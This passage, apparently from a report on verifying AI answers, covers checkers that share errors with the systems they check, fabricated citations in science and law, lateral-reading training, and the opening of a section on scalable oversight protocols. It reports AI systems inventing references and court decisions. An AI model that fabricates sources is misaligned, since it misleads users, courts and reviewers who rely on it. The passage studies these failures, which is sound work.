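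Larger models used as graders have done better on some material, including the medical statements in the audit by Wu and colleagues. But the fall from 0.88 to 0.44 is a reason to test any checker on the kind of answers it will check.

An imperfect checker can still save a lot of work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a checker flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 135 claims, 40 of them correctly. A person who checked the source for every flagged claim would find 40 of the 50 unsupported claims with 135 checks instead of 1,000. Someone who deleted the flagged claims without checking them would lose 95 supported ones.

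### When the checker makes the same mistakes

That calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes have little to do with those of the system it checks. If the system gives 100 wrong answers and the checker catches 80 percent of them, 20 get through. But if 60 of the errors come from a false belief that the checker shares, and it approves all of those, then catching 80 percent of the other 40 still leaves 68 wrong answers.

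Adding another checker of the same kind helps much less than it seems. Two checkers that failed independently would together miss only four of the 100 errors, but two that share the 60 false beliefs will miss at least 60, however carefully they work.

Approval by the checker with the shared beliefs is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. If 90 percent of answers are right and each checker approves 95 percent of those, approval by the independent checker raises the chance that an answer is right to about 98 percent. Approval by the checker with the shared beliefs would show the same green mark but raises the chance to only about 93 percent.

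Two different models can make the same error because they may have learned from the same web pages or received the same incomplete search results. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's verdict was right on 80 percent of claims when the search had found all the necessary evidence and 68 percent when it hadn't. A different model reading the same passages would have lacked the same facts. A second chatbot can repeat the first one's errors for the same reasons. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, asking a second chatbot was associated with higher accuracy, but not clearly when the first chatbot was wrong.

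However, a model can usefully check its own answer if it gets new information. A model that answered from memory may detect its error when given the relevant page and asked whether it supports the claim. Having AI systems criticize or debate each other is also meant to bring out information that a single answer doesn't reveal.

### Sending the reader to the source

Irons and colleagues explain their results with older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors. The passages saved participants from having to find the relevant text, and the explanations also supplied a conclusion.

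Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is beside them. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could open two passages for each claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64 percent opened both passages every time and only three people never opened any. Explanations didn't increase overreliance, and some participants used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. In the CSIRO experiment, by contrast, people with explanations couldn't see the article. Si and colleagues' result suggests that having passages available isn't always enough, though their participants had ten to read per claim instead of two.

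Passages and links to specific pages point readers to evidence most directly. Hedges also do this when they prompt readers to search. An explanation can too, if it contains something readers can test, such as a path through a maze or two population figures to divide. An explanation that only argues for the answer replaces readers' judgment, as does a score they accept as final.

A claim checker's red mark gives the reader a reason to open the source, while a green one suggests that they don't need to. If the checker shares an error with the author, it will mostly mark the claim green. Fok and Weld point out that people who see an explanation before forming their own view may anchor on it. A tool could therefore show the relevant passage first and reveal the AI's verdict only after the reader has decided.

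## Fabricated citations that passed professional checks

Scientists and lawyers put their names to their work, and reviewers, editors, opposing lawyers and judges also have reasons to check it. Fabricated citations, meaning references to works that don't exist, still get past them.

### A search for 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. These came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10 percent sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

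The researchers looked for each reference's title in four steps:

1. Software searched for a similar title in two large catalogs of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 percent of references.
2. A language model removed references that were probably not to academic works, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54 percent.
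4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a title if there was a clear match or if several papers cited it.

The search tolerated small differences in spelling, but some real works still had no match because no catalog listed them or the software had garbled their titles. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it. For example, if 0.5 percent of references had no match before and 0.9 percent had none later, they would estimate that 0.4 percent were fabricated, but they could not identify which ones.

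By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated citations was 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 fabricated citations for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

They call this total conservative, mainly because it excludes references that pair a real title with made-up details. The fourth step may lower it further, since a fabricated title that several papers have copied would pass as real. But the total isn't precise to six digits, because nearly two thirds of the August figure came from PubMed Central, apparently by multiplying the results from the 10 percent sample by ten. The method also counts references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. AI is still the most likely main cause, because papers whose wording showed more signs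 of AI also had more of these references.

A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, found far fewer fabricated citations. It confirmed 4,046 in biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr (2026) in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study checked only references with a standard identification number, so it would have missed made-up references without one. It called a reference fabricated only if the number belonged to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere. The two studies agree much more closely that fabricated citations are becoming more common. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated citation in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026.

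Neither study shows how often AI invents a reference when asked for one. A rate of 0.39 percent of all references could mean that AI supplied 1 percent of them and made up 39 percent of those, or that it supplied 20 percent and made up about 2 percent of those. The papers also don't show the fabricated citations that authors found and deleted before submitting.

### Where they cluster

Fabricated citations were most common in social science and computer science, and more common in papers by small teams and inexperienced researchers. On arXiv, the last-named authors on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice an unfamiliar title, and a small team has fewer people who might notice it.

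Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond a few careless authors. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that fabrications were more concentrated in a sample of 50 survey papers about AI. Four papers contained all 13 fabrications, and one of them had seven. But survey papers can cite hundreds of works, so seven may still be a small part of the list, and 50 papers are too few to generalize to the whole literature.

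Fabricated citations often carry the names of real people. The listed authors whom Zhao and colleagues could match to real researchers had published 69 percent more than those listed on comparable real references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a fabricated reference to a 2023 paper by several prominent scholars in the field who had written no papers together that year. A reviewer who knows the names may find such a reference reassuring.

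### What moderators and journals let through

The author is the first person who could catch a fabricated citation, and usually the one who can do so most easily. Searching for a title online takes about a minute, and an author who has read the work doesn't need to. An average arXiv paper has about 30 references, so checking all of them would take about half an hour.

Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 percent of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, and they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8 percent of fabricated citations got past them.

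Journals did little better with the papers they published. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, checked the published versions, and found that 85.3 percent of those references were still there. This figure may make journals look somewhat worse than they are, because some unmatched references are real works that there was no reason to remove. The data also leave out any rejections over references, since the researchers could follow only published papers.

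Even so, most of these references passed peer review and editing. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and judge the argument and methods, so many may assume that the author has checked the references. The most influential journals had the fewest fabrications and the least influential had the most, but the number did not rise steadily as influence fell.

### The cases that courts notice

Researchers had to search for the fabricated citations in journals, whereas court records contain the ones that somebody noticed at the time. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, includes a case when a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on material an AI made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fabricated citations,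 but the database doesn't try to cover those that AI didn't produce.

Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, which had more than five weeks left. He credits better AI tools for most of the decline and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. His view of the total is reasonable given that courts receive millions of filings a year, but the database can't include fabricated citations that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up.

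Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Some involve professionals. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a report in *The Guardian* that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search.

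Sometimes a made-up citation goes unchecked for a long time. Techdirt describes a California case in which one went from a Reddit post to a client's declaration, then into a letter from the client's lawyer. The opposing lawyer copied the citation into a draft order, the judge signed the order, and the citation went on to the appeal.

### A correction that repeated the error

A Nevada lawsuit shows how a fabricated citation can survive even after someone points it out. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, were suing several brothels on behalf of a woman whom the court called JD2. The judge dismissed some of the claims, and JD2's lawyers asked him to reconsider. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes the judge's account of what followed:

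1. A local lawyer used AI to help write the motion. NCOSE had six lawyers on the case, who were supposed to double-check the citations, but the errors stayed in.
2. Lawyers for Bistro, one of the defendants, looked up the citations. Their reply listed sources that didn't exist, quotations that weren't in the cited cases, and cases that didn't say what the motion claimed.
3. JD2's lawyers left the motion as it was and dismissed the complaints as quibbling. Their next brief contained misquotations as well. The NCOSE lawyers had reviewed a draft of it without reading Bistro's reply.
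4. Bistro's lawyers filed a notice listing the new misquotations.
5. About a month later, JD2's lawyers filed corrected versions, which one of the NCOSE lawyers had drafted.

The corrected motion still had two serious errors, both in citations meant to show that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is void from the start. One case, *Cross*, did not exist. The other, *Marcum*, was real but didn't address that point. Techdirt's headline refers to "more fake cases", but in the order Techdirt quotes, the judge identified only *Cross* as nonexistent. JD2's new local lawyer looked for a real authority to replace the two citations and couldn't find any.

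These errors left the argument without support, as a lawyer would have learned within minutes by looking up the two cases in step 1. Bistro's lawyers did the checking instead, more than once, and the judge ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees. In another case, a firm repaid other firms more than $55,000 after one of its lawyers filed made-up citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*.

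### When nobody is on the other side

Bistro's lawyers had an obvious reason to read their opponents' footnotes, but readers of a consultancy's report usually don't. Hale wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) that a KPMG report about AI was full of AI hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, that made-up citations are spreading. GPTZero benefits when people worry about this, but anyone can confirm that a citation is made up by searching for its title.

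The report's authors and KPMG's reviewers could have run the same searches before publication, at little cost for a firm of that size. After publication, each reader who wanted to check the report would have to repeat the work. No judge orders the publisher to compensate them, so the main penalty is embarrassment, which follows only if someone checks.

### Whether AI was to blame

A fabricated citation suggests that AI was used, but doesn't prove it. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a criminal appeal brief cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted not checking enough, but said that generative AI hadn't written that section. The court didn't establish where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI failures nevertheless listed the case under generative AI.

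The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used, either. Some courts infer AI use from the citations themselves, and the Judiciary of Guam's *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026) collects several such rulings. The inference is often sensible, since it is hard to see how a lawyer could accidentally invent a complete case with a plausible name and page number. It is weaker when the case exists but the page number is wrong, because lawyers made that mistake long before chatbots.

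The cause of a fabricated citation often makes no difference to the punishment. The Nebraska court removed the two citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

### Who has to check

Courts put that duty on whoever signs the filing. A federal appeals court for the western US recently held that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason," according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. But several lawyers can sign a filing without any of them checking it. The judge in Nevada refused to blame only the local lawyer and made both organizations pay. In a similar case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found two co-counsel at fault but fined only the one who had drafted the filing, which gives the other less reason to check next time.

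Some judges also require a written certificate about AI use. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes the rules of individual federal judges, including Judge Broderick, who requires no certificate if the lawyer used AI only for research. This exemption is strange because lawyers are likely to pick up made-up cases during research, though the general duty to check still applies. A 2026 state court rule, quoted in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, avoids the problem by requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited," whatever tools they used.

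Lawyers now have to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises them not to assume that an opponent's authorities exist. This protects clients, but it also means two sets of lawyers charge for looking up the same cases.

Academic institutions increasingly punish authors who cite nonexistent works. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, announced that it would reject papers with fabricated citations without further review. Its final checks in 2026 found such citations in more than 100 papers it had already accepted, according to Badalova and Mayr. They also cite a report in *Nature* that arXiv will ban researchers who use fabricated references.

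Wikipedia has no comparable penalties for most of its contributors, many of whom are anonymous, so it puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores a statement. That editor has to show that a reliable source directly supports it. Other editors can remove a statement that lacks such a source without proving it false. This rule makes it easy to object, but somebody still has to open the source and notice the problem.

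### Screening references at submission

A conference or court could instead run every reference through software when the author submits. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong identification numbers to works that nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
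|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker caught almost every bad reference but also flagged half of the good ones. Those false alarms would be a serious nuisance with real submissions, where bad references are rare. At arXiv's estimated rate, 100,000 references would include about 390 fabrications. A tool with RefChecker's accuracy would flag about 380 of them, along with about 50,000 good references.

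Those figures come from only three documents, and much of the trouble came from extracting references from PDF files, which conferences could avoid by asking authors for a structured list. Larger screenings have been more selective. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, for manual checking. Most such flags may still be wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a manual check of 464 suspect references confirmed only 30 as fabricated.

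If each of ICLR's flags took five minutes to resolve, the organizers would need 750 hours. If the authors had looked up all 700,000 citations at a minute each, they would have needed more than 11,000 hours. Screening therefore takes much less work in total, but the organizers have to do it instead of the people who made the mistakes.

Relying only on authors to check their references has a poor record. Scientists were already responsible for their references when the fabrications in Zhao and colleagues' data appeared, and courts have been fining lawyers since 2023. In the best-known case that year, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents, and at least six of the precedents it gave them did not exist. When challenged, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case got worldwide attention,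 but other lawyers kept making the same mistake. The threat of a fine does little to deter someone who believes the cases are real, and inexperienced authors may not know that a chatbot can make up a reference.

Software applies the same check to careful and careless authors, and it can catch an error before anybody relies on it. It also works well with the author's duty if its flags go back to the author. An author who has read the work can send a link or a copy in a minute, so a false alarm does little harm. An editor would step in only if the author couldn't produce the source. This is close to Wikipedia's burden of proof, except that the objection comes from software.

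### Real sources that don't say it

A nonexistent source is the easiest citation error to find, because a checker only has to search for the title. If reviewers and editors miss most of these, they are unlikely to catch a larger share of the real sources that don't support the claim, because that requires reading them.

An author who cites a fabricated work can't have read it, and other references in the same paper may have come from the same chatbot and also gone unread. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this. The real references in affected papers leaned toward prominent researchers, as the fabricated ones did. That fits with AI having suggested many of them, though inexperienced authors may also prefer famous names. Zhao and colleagues believe that real sources cited for claims they don't support are a more common problem than fabricated ones, but they didn't measure this.

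Court records contain many examples. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what real cases had decided. The other party noticed the errors, and the court confirmed them by reading the cases. Searching for the case names would not have revealed the errors.

Screening for nonexistent works could make these errors harder to suspect. A reviewer who finds one fabricated citation has good reason to distrust the whole list. If software flags that citation before submission, the author can delete it and leave the other unread references in place, and the reviewer will no longer have that warning. A conference could guard against this by checking several of the author's other references against their sources when it confirms a fabrication.

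*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case in Delaware. A lawyer learned that quotations in a filing didn't exist, and submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

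## Which checking skills matter and whether they can be taught

The Delaware firm's AI training didn't prevent its lawyer's errors, but one failure is weak evidence about whether training works. Researchers have learned more by watching people who check information for a living and then trying to teach their methods to others.

### How fact-checkers read a website

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles about school bullying from two organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians had a few hundred members and had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex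 couples.

All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60 percent of the students preferred the College. On average, the fact-checkers left the College's page after about half a minute to find out who ran it. One of them left after eight seconds, read about the group on Wikipedia, and came back to the article knowing what to look for.

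Eight of the ten historians left the page too, but more slowly, and most of them never looked into the organization behind it. Seven historians took the article's references as a good sign, although the list included two Yahoo blogs and an online dictionary as well as journals. Li and Aral found that people also trusted AI answers more when the answers had references, even broken ones.

Another task used minimumwage.com, a website that a public relations firm ran on behalf of restaurants and hotels. Every fact-checker traced the site to the firm, in about three and a half minutes on average. Six historians and 40 percent of the students also did, but they took about twice as long, and many needed a hint. Leaving the page wasn't always enough. One historian searched for the site's name with a space in the middle, got a page of results from the organization she was investigating, and gave up.

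When the task was to find out who had paid for a lawsuit, the students found the name sooner than the fact-checkers, but often on a partisan website. The fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking on any, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.

The study included only ten fact-checkers, and some of the websites the researchers chose hid who was behind them, which is where lateral reading helps most. The fact-checkers also knew a lot about news organizations and political websites. The comparison therefore can't show how much of their success came from a habit that other people could copy.

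### Teaching lateral reading

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 high school students who had six lessons on these methods with 228 in ordinary classes. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more. According to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), their scores doubled but still reached only half of the possible points.

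University students showed a similar mix of large gains and low final scores. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) followed 230 students in a civics course. Instructors taught lateral reading to 136 of them in six class sessions and assigned homework on it. At the end, students judged four items, such as a photograph of flowers supposedly deformed by radiation from Fukushima. Full marks on an item required looking beyond the page and reaching the right verdict. Students who had studied lateral reading earned full marks on an average of 1.07 of the four items, compared with 0.03 for the others.

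The gap partly reflects the marking, because students had to mention their searches to get full marks, and only one group had learned that searching was what mattered. But distrusting everything wouldn't have earned high marks, since several items were accurate. Before the course, students knew that sources could mislead them, but most didn't look anything up. They answered 74 percent of media literacy questions correctly, yet only 7 percent of students got full marks on even one item.

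Education Week (2023) mentions a Canadian study in which students used techniques such as lateral reading six times as often after seven hours of lessons. Even a sixfold rise could leave most students not checking, for example if the share who checked rose from 5 to 30 percent.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to judge sources, with 17,120 participants in total. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 66 percent of untrained people. For lateral reading, the effect was 0.55, or ahead of about 71 percent. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Training changed how people searched more than it improved their judgments of a source's credibility.

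The true average may be lower. About half of the effects that Fendt and colleagues collected were statistically significant, but they estimated with one test that only 16 percent would be if every study had been published. Such a gap usually means that some disappointing results went unpublished, although Fendt and colleagues consider it unlikely that missing studies distort their results.

It is also unclear how long the gains last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned lateral reading, and others learned to search for evidence about a claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though not every improvement was distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, the untrained group had improved too, and the differences between it and the trained groups were no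 longer clear.

Longer courses have done better. *Countering Misinformation Early* reports an experiment with 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages in Bihar, India. Those who took a four-month course on health misinformation were still better at separating true claims from false ones four months after it ended, according to American University (2025). In a Kenyan trial, students had ten lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 61.7 percent passed a test soon afterwards and 53.2 percent passed a year later. These courses suggest that checking skills can last, but they are weaker evidence that lateral reading does, because they covered much more than that.

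### Detection or distrust

Training people to check AI answers could make them better at finding errors or just more suspicious. Suppose that after a course, someone rejects 60 percent of wrong answers instead of 40, but also rejects 30 percent of right answers instead of 10. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, they would catch two more errors per hundred answers but reject 18 more right answers. The course would still look successful on a test that contained only wrong answers.

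The lateral reading trials mostly avoid this problem by including trustworthy material. In the German trial, learning lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while learning to search raised trust in trustworthy ones.

The evidence for training people about AI is weaker. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 US adults. Most of them read a misleading ChatGPT article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI can be biased and invent evidence. The passage lowered their trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, which recommends checking important information, changed neither.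 A correction that criticized the article's arguments did reduce its influence, and combining it with the passage worked best.

The passage may still have been useful. In the second experiment, its estimated effect was about two thirds as large as the correction's, and the difference could easily be chance. The researchers measured agreement with statements about tax policy, which depends partly on people's politics, and they didn't ask anyone to look anything up.

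In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, while 133 others did a different activity. The role-players rated their own understanding of AI higher afterwards, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. Gogovi (2026) reports in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* that students became much more confident about detecting AI's mistakes during a 13-week course. But the students rated themselves, and if their confidence rose more than their skill, they might now check less than they should.

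*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts were better at telling real images from AI-generated ones after training. It also cites earlier studies in which people caught more fakes but wrongly doubted more real images. Checking text is a different skill, because a false sentence may have no visible flaw.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that most evidence on AI courses for teachers comes from self-reports, interviews and knowledge tests. They looked instead at what happened after a course in which 87 educators learned to evaluate AI output and built their own chatbots. Across more than 17,000 messages, the educators' tests of the chatbots didn't match how people later used them, so even a conscientious tester can test the wrong things.

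None of these AI studies measured both how many of a chatbot's factual errors people caught after training and how many correct answers they rejected. For now, the case for teaching people to check chatbots rests mainly on the older work with websites. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* lesson already applies lateral reading to chatbots, a reasonable approach that has not yet been tested.

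### A working order for checks

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that students often judge AI answers by intuition, without a systematic way to verify them. Checking answers in the following order would give them one.

1. Decide by the stakes whether to check. Someone who starts with the stakes won't skip an important check just because the answer sounds right.
2. Split the answer into single claims. One sentence can contain a true date and a false number, and a source may support only the date.
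3. Pick the claims that the conclusion depends on. If the decision would stay the same even if a claim were false, that claim can wait.
4. Confirm that the source exists. This takes about a minute, and there is no point in doing anything else with a source that doesn't.
5. Find the passage and test whether it supports the claim. A matching number isn't enough, because it may describe a different group, period or measure.
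6. Judge the source by lateral reading. This comes after the test for support, since it doesn't matter who published a page that never makes the claim.
7. Search independently for what the answer left out. The links in an answer lead only to what the system chose to cite.
8. Stop, and record what remains unchecked. Otherwise the next reader may assume that somebody has checked everything.

Only lateral reading is supported by many teaching trials. Support for reading the source passage comes from a different kind of study, the CSIRO experiment, in which people caught about twice as many errors with passages from the source as with an AI's explanation. But the researchers found the passages for them, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn to find the right passage themselves.

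The evidence on independent searching is mixed. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched for information about a false news story became more likely to believe it, especially when they copied the story's own words. The German trial did not find this effect among people who had learned how to search. It therefore makes sense to search in neutral words, such as "streetlight costs" instead of "streetlights that pay for themselves".

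The remaining steps rest on reasoning, though there is some indirect support for splitting an answer into claims. Blanchard and colleagues report that in the study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the people most often misled by planted errors copied whole paragraphs from the chatbot, while those who did better first made sure they understood the task. But careful people may also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the full sequence of steps.

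### An audit of six claims

Suppose the clerk of a small town asks a chatbot whether to spend $160,000 replacing the town's 400 streetlights with LEDs. The chatbot recommends doing so and supports its recommendation with six claims and four citations. The example is invented, including the times.

| Claim | Cited source | What the clerk finds | Verdict | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar town cut its lighting electricity by 60 percent | The town's report | The same figure, for similar lamps | Supported | 3 |
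| That town's lamps paid for themselves in four years | A trade magazine | A grant covered half the price | Partly supported | 4 |
| The lamps last 20 years | A research institute | The page agrees, but lamp makers fund the institute | Supported by a doubtful source | 6 |
| Road accidents at night don't increase | A journal article | The article doesn't exist | Fabricated citation | 2 |
| Maintenance costs fall by half | None | Two other towns report similar savings | Confirmed elsewhere | 5 |
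| LEDs contain no mercury | None | Nothing, since it wouldn't affect the decision | Unchecked | 0 |

Checking the claims takes 20 minutes. The clerk also spends three minutes splitting up the answer and choosing what to check, and ten searching for anything the answer left out. That search turns up a guide for town councils, which warns that some towns pay their power company a fixed yearly charge for each lamp. The clerk checks the town's contract and finds such a charge. Until the town negotiates new terms, using less electricity won't save it any money.

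The whole audit takes 33 minutes. Checking only that the four sources exist would have taken about five, and would have shown that the article about accidents was fabricated. But the other three sources are real, so the clerk would have missed the institute's funding, the fixed charge, and the grant, without which the lamps would have taken eight years to pay for themselves. Deleting the fabricated citation would have made the answer look more reliable without fixing its most expensive problems.

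The audit doesn't show that LEDs are a bad purchase. Accidents may well not increase, but the clerk needs another source for that, and should tell the council that both this question and how long the lamps last are still open. Half an hour of checking is reasonable for a $160,000 decision, though it would be far too much for a $10 bulb at home.

### What subject knowledge lets a checker see

A lighting engineer would probably have asked about the fixed charge straight away. The clerk found it only because somebody had written a guide that happened to come up in the search.

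The main advantage of knowing a subject is being able to notice errors in an answer. Lateral reading helps an outsider judge who published a page, but it doesn't reveal that a number is ten times too large or that an answer has left out the usual exception. Wineburg and McGrew cite research in which people who knew more about cars found more of the errors in Wikipedia. Specialists also know which words to search for and which claims a conclusion depends on. Gogovi warns that AI's mistakes in research often fit the field and agree with each other, so little stands out to a newcomer. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their warning about AI had little effect because readers knew they should be skeptical but didn't know what was wrong with the economics.

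Expertise can also lead people astray. When asked who had paid for the lawsuit, one of the historians went to the original documents, as historians learn to do, and spent almost three minutes in a court filing that never named the backer. Feeling familiar with a subject, which isn't the same as knowing it, can mislead people too. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer.

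People acquire much of this knowledge while looking for something else. A search for how long a lamp lasts also turns up what lamps usually cost and what goes wrong with them, which makes the next wrong answer easier to recognize. A person who receives only the answer learns none of this, and checking one sentence against one passage teaches only a little of it. Gogovi similarly argues that students who have AI summarize a paper learn neither what is in it nor how to read papers efficiently.

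### Whether the skill fades

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Melumad and Yun found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries gave less substantial advice than people who had searched, though that was after a single session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false information but didn't give them lasting skill at recognizing it themselves.

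Lau and colleagues review research suggesting that people who hand work to AI get less practice in reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which unguided use encouraged people to hand over their thinking without improving their reasoning, while structured prompts led them to think more critically. To get the same benefit, Gogovi's course requires students to be able to explain and defend every claim they submit, whoever or whatever wrote it.

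These findings are far from enough to predict that AI will erode the judgment of pharmacists or lawyers. To test that prediction, researchers would have to follow professionals for years and regularly have them work without AI. The risk is probably greater for beginners, because a pharmacist who trained before chatbots has already done the reading. If so, the effect could take years to appear, since experienced colleagues would keep catching the errors that beginners miss.

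Lateral reading is less of a worry than subject knowledge. If students can learn the basics in six lessons, adults who have lost the habit can probably relearn it. Subject knowledge takes years to build, and no short course can replace it.

### Why nobody can check everything

At 33 minutes an answer, the clerk could audit about 15 answers in a working day and do nothing else. People will therefore ignore advice to verify everything that AI produces, and they may check nothing or just whatever happens to look odd.

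It makes sense to check most carefully where a mistake would do the most harm and where the system is known to fail. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that users verified more when they thought an error could have serious consequences. Gogovi recommends checking every reference that a chatbot writes from memory, because he estimates that it gets 30 to 50 percent of bibliographic details wrong. When a tool extracts facts from papers it has been given, he considers checking a sample of 25 percent sufficient for most research.

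Checking a sample is a better way to decide whether to check the rest than to confirm that the rest is correct. If four of 40 extracted facts are wrong, a random ten will include at least one of them about 70 percent of the time, and the reader will know to check the others. If only one is wrong, a sample of ten will miss it three times out of four. That risk may be acceptable in a background summary, but not in a table of drug doses.

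Known failure patterns also go out of date. A reader who learned in 2023 to look for invented references may now be using a chatbot that searches the web and cites real pages. Its typical mistake is to overstate their claims, which a careful check for invented references would miss.

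## Protocols designed to make an AI's work checkable

Readers who sample claims or open sources have to work with the answer as the AI wrote it. Researchers who study scalable oversight also look for ways to make the AI do part of the checking. Their theories usually involve a judge, the person or weaker model that decides whether a stronger system's output is right. The judge can't redo the work. For example, a judge might have one afternoon to accept or reject years' worth of research by an AI system.

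The system therefore has to supply something that the judge can check in an afternoon and that would be hard to supply for a wrong result. The Jacobian counterexample could be checked this way, but most work can't. A protocol, meaning a set of rules about who states what and who may question it, can sometimes make such a check possible.

### Questions that expose a false claim

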